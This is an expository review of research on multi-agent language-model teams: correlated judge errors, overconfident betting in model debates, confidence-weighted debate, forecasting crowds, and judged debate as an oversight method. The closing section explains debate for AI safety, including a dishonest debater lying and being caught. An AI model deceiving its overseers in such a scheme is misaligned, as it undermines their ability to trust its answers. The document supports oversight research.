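Ten agents whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.5 are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8 independent agents. A hundred would be worth 1.98. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here, however many agents join.

| Panel | Number of judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
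| Models from seven developers, 2024–2025 (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading and five small open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The second row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked a panel of models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a similar test, the best member was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of task and still found only about two effective votes.

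The correlation has to be measured between the models' errors, since two perfect models would give identical answers without sharing any mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) warns that calculating it from all answers makes accurate models look dependent. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculated a correlation of 0.52 from all the answers of five models, which would make them worth 1.6 independent models. They are probably worth more than that, because the models presumably agreed on many packages because they were right.

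The effective number also does not predict how often a majority vote is right, as both Hossain and colleagues and *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) point out. Suppose ten agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors correlate at 0.5. This could happen in at least two ways. In the first, which follows an example in *The Phases of Hierarchy*, all ten copy one shared answer on half of the questions and answer independently on the rest. In the second, they never copy, but 30% of the questions are misleading. Each agent is right only 21% of the time on those questions and 91% of the time on the rest.

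| | Independent errors | Shared answer on half the questions | Misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Majority is right (ties count half) | 90% | 80% | 71% |
| An 8–2 vote is right | 99% | 99% | 56% |
| A unanimous vote is right | 99.98% | 71% | 90% |

If the agents sometimes all copy a shared answer, an 8–2 vote is more reliable than a unanimous one, because any dissent proves that they did not copy. If some questions are misleading instead, the majority in an 8–2 vote is right only slightly more than half the time, because such a vote usually means either that slightly fewer agents than usual got a normal question right or that slightly more than usual got a misleading one right. An observer who knows only the agents' accuracy, their correlation and the vote cannot tell which case applies, and so cannot tell how likely the majority is to be right.

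### Reading a vote share as a probability

An answer's vote share differs from its probability of being right, even when agents are independent. If each agent is right 70% of the time, an answer that wins a 6–4 vote is 84% likely to be right, not 60%. Shared errors usually matter more when the vote is unanimous or close to it. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 90.9% of them. The vote share would give 100%, and treating the votes as independent would give 99.99%.

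The same applies to newer and more accurate models. Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, as in Hossain and colleagues' measurements. When they agree on which of two responses is better, they are wrong about 5% of the time. An overseer who assumed their errors were independent would expect them to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Before the agents communicate, the share that votes for an answer carries information, but only a record of past results can turn that share into a probability that the answer is right. The simplest method is to give the same panel questions with known answers and count how often the leading answer was right at each split of the vote. Hossain and colleagues likewise recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. The record has to come from similar questions, since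 agents that are reliable on ordinary questions may fail together on misleading ones.

Agents' track record from before they saw one another's answers no longer applies afterward. In Hao and colleagues' support experiment, which used invented peers, GPT-4o was right 89% of the time when three of its four peers gave the right answer and 14% when only one did. An agent that depends so much on its peers adds little evidence by agreeing with them. A strong tendency to follow the majority can also turn a narrow split into a unanimous vote with no new evidence. People, too, grow more confident when they see agreement that somebody has selected for them.

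Discussion may still improve the answer, as it did in Pitre and colleagues' experiments, but there the agents' initial agreement predicted whether the answer was right better than their final confidence did. An overseer could therefore use the answer the agents reach after discussion, but estimate how likely it is to be right from their first votes, by checking how often discussions that began with a similar split ended with the right answer.

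## Two language models argue opposite sides and rate their chances

When two agents are told to argue opposite sides, neither can give in to the other, but both can still become overconfident if each grows surer during the debate that it is winning. Pradyumna Prasad and Minh Nguyen tested this in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025). They used ten models available in early 2025, from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to commercial models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. The models debated six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market instead of each setting its own carbon tax.

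Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech. The two models wrote at the same time, so neither saw the other's latest speech until the next round. After each speech, each model bet from 0 to 100 on its own chance of winning and explained the bet in private notes.

The researchers ran 60 debates in each of four set-ups. In one, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself, and the researchers told it in the prompt that its opponent was an equally competent copy. In one of these three set-ups, they also told it that its chance of winning was exactly 50%. In another, the models could see each other's bets.

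| Set-up | Average bet after opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Debates where both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies told that the odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Copies with public bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Average confidence rose in every set-up, though not for every model. In debates between different models, Gemma 3 27B went from 67.5% to 88.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 65.4% to 64.0%. Models also differed widely around the average of exactly 50% in the third row. Gemini 2.0 Flash opened at 36% and Qwen-Max at 43%, and these two account for half of the average rise of 7 points. o3-mini bet 50% at the start and at the end.

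Making the bets public made almost no difference. Under the equal weight view, a model should move towards 50% when it learns that an equally competent opponent is just as sure of winning. These models became more confident instead, although they may have had reason to suspect that a public bet was a bluff.

### Why the two sides' confidence should total 100%

Nobody needs to know who won these debates to see that the models were overconfident. Let a and b be the two sides' confidence that they will win. A calibrated debater's average confidence equals the share of debates it wins, and every debate has exactly one winner, so

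E[a] + E[b] = Pr(A wins) + Pr(B wins) = 1.

The average bet in any round should therefore be 50%. In debates between different models, the final bets averaged 83.3%, so the models were overconfident by 33 points on average. Their expected calibration error must be at least 0.33, no matter which side won each debate.

Prasad and Nguyen go further and call it mathematically impossible for both sides of one debate to be highly confident. That is true only if the two sides have the same information and assess it in the same way. Suppose each side's speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin toss breaks ties. A debater who has seen only its own speech should be 75% confident if the speech is strong and 25% confident if it is weak. Both speeches are strong in a quarter of debates, so in those debates both sides are 75% confident even though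 each is perfectly calibrated.

But in another quarter of debates, both sides would be only 25% confident, which brings the average back to 50%. In the experiment, both sides ended above 50% in all 60 debates between different models, so there were no low bets to balance the high ones. By then, both sides also had nearly the same information, since each had read everything except the opponent's closing speech.

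What the models learned during the debate cannot justify the rise in confidence either. A good speech should make one debater more confident and the opponent less confident, so average confidence should stay at 50% in every round.

### What the bets do and do not measure

A bet on winning measures a debater's confidence in winning the debate, not their confidence that the motion is right. A debater can think a carbon market is a bad idea and still be 80% sure of winning the argument for it. The rising bets therefore don't show polarization about policy, because the models never said which side they thought was right.

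Two equally able debaters may also have unequal chances if one side of the motion is easier to argue. A jury of six AI judges, made up of two copies each of three models, awarded 71.7% of the debates between different models to the side opposing the motion. If that reflects a real advantage, the model opposing the motion could reasonably have bet 72% and its opponent 28%. The prompt's statement that a model debating a copy of itself had exactly even odds by definition would also be wrong. The two bets should still average 50%, because the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%.

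The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of the debates, and the researchers did not rely on its verdicts. Without reliable verdicts, nobody can measure discrimination, which is whether the winners bet more than the losers. If one side bets 90% and the other 80%, an observer could rescale the bets to 53% and 47% so that they total 100%, but nobody knows whether even that small difference means anything.

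The betting rules may have distorted the numbers too. As the researchers described them to the model that later analysed the bets, the winner received both stakes and the loser lost its own. Suppose a debater with a chance p of winning bets b against an opponent's bet of c. Its expected gain is

pc − (1 − p)b,

which is highest when it bets nothing. If the winner instead collects its own stake as profit as well, the expected gain is (2p − 1)b + pc, and anyone with a chance above 50% should bet the maximum. Neither rule rewards a debater for betting its true probability. One model wrote in its private notes that its copy would surely bet high, so it should bet the maximum too.

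Such reasoning seems to have been uncommon. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared the bets with the private notes and judged that models had bet more than their notes supported in 3% of cases when different models debated, and in 10% to 12% when copies of the same model did. The notes may not include everything that influenced a bet, but deliberate overbetting this infrequent could not produce an average of 83%.

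### People who argue a side they did not choose

Human debaters also overrate their chances. In *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance* (2007), Jonathan Meer and Edward Van Wesep compared US college debaters' predictions with their results. Debaters' predictions became more accurate with experience but remained overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen report that the students gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, close to the models' opening bets, but that the students' predictions had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for models debating a different model. The students may therefore have been distinguishing debates they were likely to win from those they were likely to lose, while most models gave a similar number every time.

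Arguing a side can also change what people believe about the subject. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random and debaters have 15 minutes to prepare. Before the debaters knew the motion or their side, those who would argue for it and those who would argue against it had the same beliefs about relevant facts. After preparing, those arguing for the motion rated facts that would help their case about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did.

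The debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill didn't matter. The two sides' answers still totalled about 106%. After an hour of debate, the gap between the sides on facts had gone from 7 points to 5, and the gap in confidence had gone from 7 points to 8 at the two competitions that measured it again. Neither change was statistically significant. The debaters had been listening, though, since they could list 25% more arguments for the other side than before.

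Schwardmann and colleagues paid for accuracy with a rule that, unlike the models' bets, rewards honest probabilities. A debater's chance of winning a prize was one minus the squared error of the answer, so the Brier score is one minus the average chance. The debaters scored 0.344 when the prize was €5 and 0.347 when it was €50, so a tenfold increase did not improve their accuracy. Adjudicators, who answered the same questions without having a side to argue, scored 0.307, though some of that difference may come from the adjudicators' greater experience. Both groups did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

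This happens partly because people prepare one-sided material and then forget to allow for it. The debaters thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. In a statistical analysis, this imbalance accounted for 44% of the effect on the debaters' confidence in their side, but only 14% of the effect on their factual beliefs.

Other experiments suggest that wanting to persuade somebody is enough to raise confidence, even without an opponent. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave people a demanding task, then told half of them they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. Those people privately rated their own performance higher than the other half rated theirs. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people who expected to persuade others looked for feedback in a way that made good news more likely,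 and that the resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

### What could make the models' confidence rise

Models may prepare one-sided material in the same way, and the prompts encouraged it. Under the instructions for the closing speech, each model had to show why its evidence was stronger, expose gaps in the opponent's replies and explain why any points it had lost did not undermine its case. Each model placed its final bet just after writing this speech.

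The best evidence for this explanation comes from a prompt that asked models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. In debates between copies of the same model, confidence then rose by only 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points under the usual prompt. Koriat and colleagues similarly found that writing down an opposing reason makes people less overconfident. However, the opening bets were no lower than usual, so one-sided reasoning may explain much of the rise but not why models started so high.

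The high opening bets could come from training. Prasad and Nguyen cite research showing that training on human preferences makes models express too much confidence, but they did not test models without that training, so they could not isolate its effect. The overconfidence is also not completely fixed, because a single sentence about even odds lowered the average opening bet to 50%.

Another possibility is that debaters think mostly about themselves. In *Are People Excessive or Judicious in Their Egocentrism?*, Windschitl, Rose and colleagues (2008) describe how people are too optimistic about winning easy contests and too pessimistic about winning hard ones, as if the conditions affected only them. They add that this may be partly rational, since people know more about themselves than about their rivals. A model that has written a fluent speech could make the same mistake by not accounting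 for its opponent's fluency. If so, we would expect models to bet below 50% on motions they find hard to argue, but six motions chosen to be balanced can't test this.

Reminders about the opponent had a limited effect. Models that knew they faced a copy of themselves started out 9 points less confident than models that faced a different opponent. When the researchers described the copy as a highly skilled debater, confidence still rose from 63.9% to 70.6%. Distrust is also unlikely to have caused the rise. An opponent's denial can strengthen a model's belief if the model thinks the opponent is wrong more often than chance, but the models had little reason to think this of a copy of themselves.

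Rereading a growing transcript might also raise a model's confidence. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 72.7% of cases when the persuasion relied on information such as relevant facts, so text in a conversation can affect a model's answers. But the opponent's speeches take up as much of the transcript as the model's own, so rereading could raise both sides' confidence only if each model gave more weight to its own speeches. To test this, researchers could show the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model that has no side and ask it who will win. They could also have a model write three speeches with no opponent and check whether its confidence still rises.

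Models can keep their confidence under criticism even when they have not been assigned a side. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models answered questions about cause and effect and debated when their answers differed. A model that defended its answer did not become less confident, and one that changed its mind usually became more confident. Some of that extra confidence was justified, because debate corrected 577 answers that the first speaker had got wrong with over 90% confidence. But in a contest between two models with one winner, the average chance of winning is always 50%, so any rise in average confidence above that is an error.

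However, exchanging arguments did not consistently raise overconfidence in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, where the copies had no sides to defend. Having a side to defend may therefore matter, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to establish this.

None of this evidence shows whether models come to believe the side they argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four models' views on 145 subjective questions before the models debated. The models, which included o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, were more persuasive when they argued for a view they already held, although in a separate comparison their arguments against their own views were rated as better written. Asking the models for their views again after the debate would test whether they had persuaded themselves, as the competition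 study did with people.

### Evidence from 2026

No one appears to have published a repetition of the betting experiment with models from 2026. The debates cost only about $13 to generate, so repeating them would be cheap. A new version would be more informative if it used a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, asked for a bet before the model wrote anything, and used questions with known answers, so that researchers could measure discrimination as well as average overconfidence.

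Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, suggest that a model's role affects how well its confidence signals reasoning failures. They paired a Constructor, which builds a case, with an Auditor, which attacks it, and measured confidence from token probabilities. When the task was to score work against a set of criteria, low confidence identified serious reasoning failures with an AUROC of 0.804 for the Constructor but only 0.634 for the Auditor. An overseer who used one confidence threshold for both would therefore miss more of the Auditor's failures or raise more false alarms about its reasoning.

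## Mixed teams of models that state their confidence

Copies of one model gain little from reading each other's answers, partly because they often start with the same answer and partly because they have no good way to tell which reply to trust. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix both problems by starting debates from more varied answers and training the copies to state their confidence and take account of the others' confidence. Other researchers have gone further and combined different models in one team.

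### Varied starting answers

An ordinary debate between five copies of a model begins with five sampled answers. Zhu and colleagues instead sampled ten and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. Suppose two of the ten samples are right and the other eight share one wrong answer. Five samples picked at random would include no right answer 22% of the time, while five picked for variety would always include at least one. In the experiments, picking for variety raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B, both open models from 2024.

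Variety is a disadvantage when most samples are right. Suppose seven of the ten samples give the right answer and the other three give three different wrong ones. The varied five then contain all four answers, and the right one gets only two of the five votes. An overseer can no longer use the first vote to estimate how likely an answer is to be right, because the selection has changed the vote.

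Zhu and colleagues prove that starting with varied answers cannot make debate worse on average, but the proof assumes that the chance of success never falls as the number of different answers rises. The example suggests that this assumption may fail on easy questions. Over 26,624 cases, the number of different starting answers also correlated only weakly with the gain from debate (0.07 for Qwen and 0.019 for Llama).

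### Why confidence can change the average

Each copy also gave a confidence from 0 to 10. Zhu and colleagues trained the copies with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives rewards for good outputs. If w is the confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward for confidence was proportional to

z log w + (1 − z) log(1 − w).

A model with a chance p of being right earns the highest reward on average by stating a confidence of w = p. The copies also earned a reward for answering correctly after reading their peers' answers and confidence, so they could earn more by learning which peers to believe.

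The argument that debate changes nothing on average assumes that each answer a copy reads adds one ball to its urn. Suppose instead that confident answers add two balls and unsure ones add one. A copy has three balls for the right answer and two for wrong ones, and it reads one answer from a peer that is also right 60% of the time.

| Balls added by a right answer | Balls added by a wrong answer | Copy's average chance of being right afterwards |
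|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 1 | 62.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 57.1% |

Zhu and colleagues prove the general version: the average belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more likely to be right. This condition is about discrimination, not calibration. Copies that always stated their long-run accuracy of 60% would be calibrated, but every answer would add the same number of balls and the average would stay at 60%. Confidence also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong answers to the same question. A model that is surer on easy questions than on hard ones discriminates well overall, but this doesn't help its copies choose between two answers to one question.

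### What each addition contributed

The table averages accuracy over six sets of questions, with five copies and five rounds.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| Vote without exchange | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Varied start only | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Trained confidence only | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied start and trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |
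| Varied start and training to pick the best answer, without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |

With both a varied start and stated confidence, debate scored about two points higher than a plain vote. Confidence contributed more than the varied start, since removing the varied start lowered Qwen's score by half a point and didn't change Llama's. On MMLU, debate with only a varied start scored about two points lower than a plain vote for both models.

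The comparison with voting somewhat favors the new method, because the varied start used ten samples and the vote used five. Training may also have improved the copies' first answers. To isolate training's effect on revision, Zhu and colleagues gave trained copies of Qwen the first answers from an ordinary debate. The trained copies corrected more errors and kept more right answers than untrained ones. They might have done as well by revising alone, as Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies did. These results concern accuracy and don't show whether the team's final confidence was calibrated.

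*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead preserved variety during the debate. Before each round, another model picked the replies that disagreed most with each other and with the majority, and the agents read only those. With four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, average accuracy was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than with a plain vote. The agents could also see each other's confidence, taken from token probabilities, but adding only this to ordinary debate changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +1.1 points. Models may need training to make use of a peer's confidence.

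### When the surer model is wrong

The same stated confidence may also correspond to different accuracy in different models. Suppose one model always states 95% confidence and is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, while another always states 80% and is right on 80%. If their mistakes are independent, the overconfident model is right in only 37% of their disagreements, yet a team that follows the more confident model adopts its answer every time.

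Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, studied this in debates between GPT-4o mini and either Llama 3.1 70B or the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Each model gave its reasons, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100, then revised them over two rounds after reading the other's response. If they still disagreed, the answer with the higher score won. Lin and Hooi corrected each model's scores separately by fitting a curve to its results on questions with known answers. In the example, this would lower the first model's 95% to 70%, and the more reliable model's answer would win.

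Correction made the most difference for scores taken from token probabilities. When GPT-4o mini and Phi-4 disagreed on MMLU and one of them was right, the right one had the higher uncorrected score in 61% of cases before the exchange and in only 27% after one round. With corrected scores, the figures were 67% and 57%. The team's final accuracy was 80.1% with uncorrected scores, 80.5% with no scores at all, and 83.5% with corrected ones.

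The fall from 61% to 27% may partly reflect which disagreements remained. If the less confident model tends to concede when the more confident one is right, the remaining disagreements are mostly those in which the more confident one is wrong. An overseer should therefore be especially careful about using confidence to settle a disagreement after the models have talked.

Correction mattered less when the models stated their confidence. The same pair scored 82.9% on MMLU without correction and 83.4% with it, and the pair with Llama did slightly better on competition mathematics without correction. Across all eight combinations of partner and test, debates with corrected stated scores scored 2.9 to 4.8 points higher than debates without scores. Some of this gain came from how the system chose the final answer, since it settled disagreements at random when it had no scores. Each model's own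 final answers also improved.

In a later test, Lin and Hooi's method helped on only one of five tasks. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tried it on 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used an accuracy measure called weighted F1 to compare each pair with whichever of its two models had done better beforehand. The method gained about 4 points on MMLU but lost about 3 to 8 on the other four tasks, which covered reading questions, hate speech and writers' stances on an issue. Ordinary debate without confidence scores had almost the same gains and losses.

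### One confidence figure for the team

An overseer usually needs one confidence figure for the team's answer, and reporting only the surer model's confidence ignores the evidence from the other. In 2024, Ruixin Yang and colleagues proposed collaborative calibration, in which models deliberate to improve both their answers and the accuracy of their stated confidence. Elahi and colleagues later worked out how to combine the confidence two models state before and after reading each other's reasoning.

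Their main method first corrects all four scores with fitted curves. A model's second answer then replaces its first only if its confidence has risen by more than a threshold learned from questions with known answers. This leaves one answer and one score for each model. If c is a score, let ℓ = log(c / (1 − c)) be its log-odds. The log-odds for the team's answer are

- w(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂) if the models agree
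- w|ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| if they disagree, in which case the team takes the surer model's answer.

Upco is a multiplicative rule for combining the confidence of two peers with independent evidence. Two models that have read each other's reasoning do not have independent evidence, so the method fits a discount, w, to past results. When w is 1, the rule for agreement is the same as upco. The median w was 0.65, and w was below 1 in 118 of 120 fitted cases. If two models agree at 80% each, upco gives 94%, and the median discount lowers this to 86%. If they disagree, one at 80% and the other at 70%, the same discount lowers the team's confidence from 63% to 59%.

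The discount lowered the expected calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 for token confidence and from 0.112 to 0.063 for stated confidence, without changing any of the team's answers. The combined score also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better than a single model's confidence or the confidence after an ordinary debate. Elahi and colleagues measured this by discarding the least confident answers step by step and tracking the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy over all answers stayed close to the better model's, between 0.9 points lower and 3.4 points higher, so the main benefit was a more useful confidence figure.

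Combining only the models' first answers worked significantly worse, which suggests that the second answers added information. They might have added as much if each model had just tried again.

### Confidence from self-checking

A medical study separated the effects of self-checking and pooling several opinions, and self-checking improved calibration more. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, gave four copies of Qwen2.5-7B the roles of specialists in lungs, the heart, nerves and digestion. The copies answered without seeing each other's answers, which were then pooled.

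In the self-check, each copy wrote four factual questions based on its own explanation. It answered them once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The system then reduced the copy's confidence in proportion to the share of questions on which the two answers differed, so one mismatch in four would lower 90% to 67.5%. The table gives results on 250 questions from US medical licensing exams, chosen mainly because the specialists disagreed about them.

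| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 89.9% | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist with self-check | 54.4% | 42.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists pooled | 57.2% | 90.5% | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four pooled with self-check | 59.2% | 56.9% | 0.091 | 0.630 |

Pooling alone barely improved calibration, while self-checking halved the error for one specialist by replacing strong overconfidence with milder underconfidence. Combining the two gave a calibration error of 0.091 on the US questions, but 0.176 on 250 questions from Indian medical exams, where the full system's average confidence was almost the same (54.8%) and its accuracy was only 44.0%. The self-check seems to lower confidence to about 55% whatever the accuracy, so calibration looks best when the model is right a little more than half the time. Even on the US questions,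 confidence was a weak guide to which answers were right (AUROC 0.630).

### A weaker partner

A model that makes different mistakes from its teammates may also make more mistakes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) built teams of three agents from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the older, weaker Mistral 7B. The agents exchanged answers and reasons for two rounds without stating their confidence. Working alone, GPT-4o mini answered 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly, Llama 55.6% and Mistral 34.0%.

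| Team | Vote without exchange | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 61.6% | 57.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 51.8% | 43.6% |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Three GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 82.2% |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 82.8% | 80.8% |
| One GPT-4o mini, two Llama | 65.0% | 68.0% |
| One of each | 57.8% | 63.4% |

A team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent scored 12 points lower after debate than a single Llama. Debate helped some mixed teams, but none of those in the table beat GPT-4o mini alone. On common-sense questions, every team did worse after debate than with a plain vote. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and promising them a payoff for right answers did not stop this.

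Reliable confidence could prevent much of this damage. Suppose one agent is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and two partners are each right on 60%, all independently. A majority vote is right only 79% of the time. If the team multiplies the agents' odds instead, it is right 90% of the time, because the partners' combined 2.25 to 1 can't outweigh the stronger agent's 9 to 1. The partners still help the team judge how confident to be, which should be 95% when both agree with the stronger agent and 80% when both disagree.

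### Forecasters that see each other's estimates

Forecasting tests probabilities directly, since models have to give a probability for each event. Early work pooled forecasts without any exchange between the models. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024) found that the median forecast of a group of models had a Brier score of 0.20, close to a human crowd's 0.19.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, let models read each other's forecasts and reasons and then revise their own forecasts once. Each team was either GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together or three copies of one of them. The models forecast 202 events from a 2025 tournament, and the team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

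| Team | Background information | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.162 | 0.153 |
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.153 | 0.145 |
| Three copies | Same for all | 0.171 | 0.177 |
| Three copies | Different for each | 0.169 | 0.170 |

Only the improvement in the top row was statistically significant. It was about as large as the advantage mixed teams with the same information already had over copies before the exchange. Plots of stated probability against how often events happened showed no consistent change, so the better scores are not evidence of better calibration.

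A lower score can also come from talk that merely makes overconfident models less sure. *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), an anonymous workshop submission, tested groups of 20 copies of older models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 483 questions. Conversation improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's Brier score from 0.445 to 0.319, still worse than always saying 50%. The study also moved every forecast p towards 50% by the formula

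(1 − λ)p + 0.5λ,

choosing the best λ for each model. After this correction, forecasts made with and without conversation scored about the same. For these models, the cheap correction made the conversation unnecessary.

### Differences in model, information and role

Using different models helps a forecasting team only to the extent that their errors differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from a pool of five models on 113 questions. The best team took two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model alone, but it was the hardest to replace. Leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out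 GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) fitted a rule for combining 15 models. The weight a model received correlated at 0.48 with the independence of its errors and hardly at all with its accuracy. Many current models make similar errors. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that averaging several models' football forecasts improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average model's, because the forecasts were so similar. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors, which makes three models worth about 1.2 independent ones.

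Designers can also make agents differ by giving them different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, had three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 375 events from the prediction market Polymarket. All three read the most relevant half of the documents on each question, and the system divided the rest among them.

| Evidence | What the copies exchanged | Brier score |
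|---|---|---|
| Partly divided | Forecasts and reasons | 0.178 |
| Same for all | Forecasts and reasons | 0.193 |
| Partly divided | Nothing | 0.206 |
| Partly divided | Forecasts only | 0.211 |

The copies benefited from each other's evidence only when they explained their forecasts, as in the example of the two coins. The advantage of dividing the evidence is less certain. The best set-up averaged 0.189 over three runs, so the 0.178 was a good run, and the lead over the set-up with shared evidence may be mostly luck. The benefit of the exchange is clearer, because the average without it was 0.208.

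Schneider and Schramm found no extra benefit from dividing information, but their background information had not significantly improved forecasts to begin with, so the models had little of value to pass on. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) recommends that studies report both how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps. Without both figures, a reader cannot tell whether a gain came from differences between the models or from differences in their evidence.

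Assigning roles to agents has the weakest support. Martinez's four specialists answered an average of 57.2% of the US exam questions correctly, and pooling their answers without self-checks gave the same accuracy. Pooling appeared to gain 2.8 points over one specialist because the comparison used the lung specialist, which scored below the average of the four. Lin and Hooi also tested a design that orders one model to oppose the other's answer, and it did worse than ordinary debate in seven of eight comparisons. The opposing model often had to argue against answers it would have given itself. Until a test shows that agents with different roles make different mistakes, an overseer should count their agreement as little more than one opinion.

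## Judges who hear two AI debaters

When the models in a team disagree, they have to settle on an answer among themselves or by a voting rule. In judged debate, an outside judge chooses the answer, and an overseer relies on that judge's calibration when deciding whether to act on the verdict or ask for another check.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed judged debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. The debate is a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

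"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport or compare the two places in every detail, because each debater has a reason to raise the strongest objection to the other's answer.

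The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Counting primes shows how this could work. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes between 1 and 16, when there are six. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and since her two numbers have to add up to seven, at least one is wrong. Bob names a half she has miscounted, and Alice has to split that half and give a count for each part. After four splits she has made a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 15 is prime, and the judge can check it. For a range of a billion numbers, thirty splits would be enough.

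Irving and colleagues prove that a judge who can make only quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by listening to two perfect debaters. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found.

However, Bob may have to count the primes himself to know which half to challenge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory lets the honest debater take exponentially many steps, which limits the theory's use. The paper presents versions of debate in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one takes exponentially many.

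These theorems assume that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the final check right. Only experiments can show whether lies are harder to defend than the truth in an ordinary argument. The judge has to rely on the arguments alone, because researchers usually assign the sides and debating models overrate their chances of winning.

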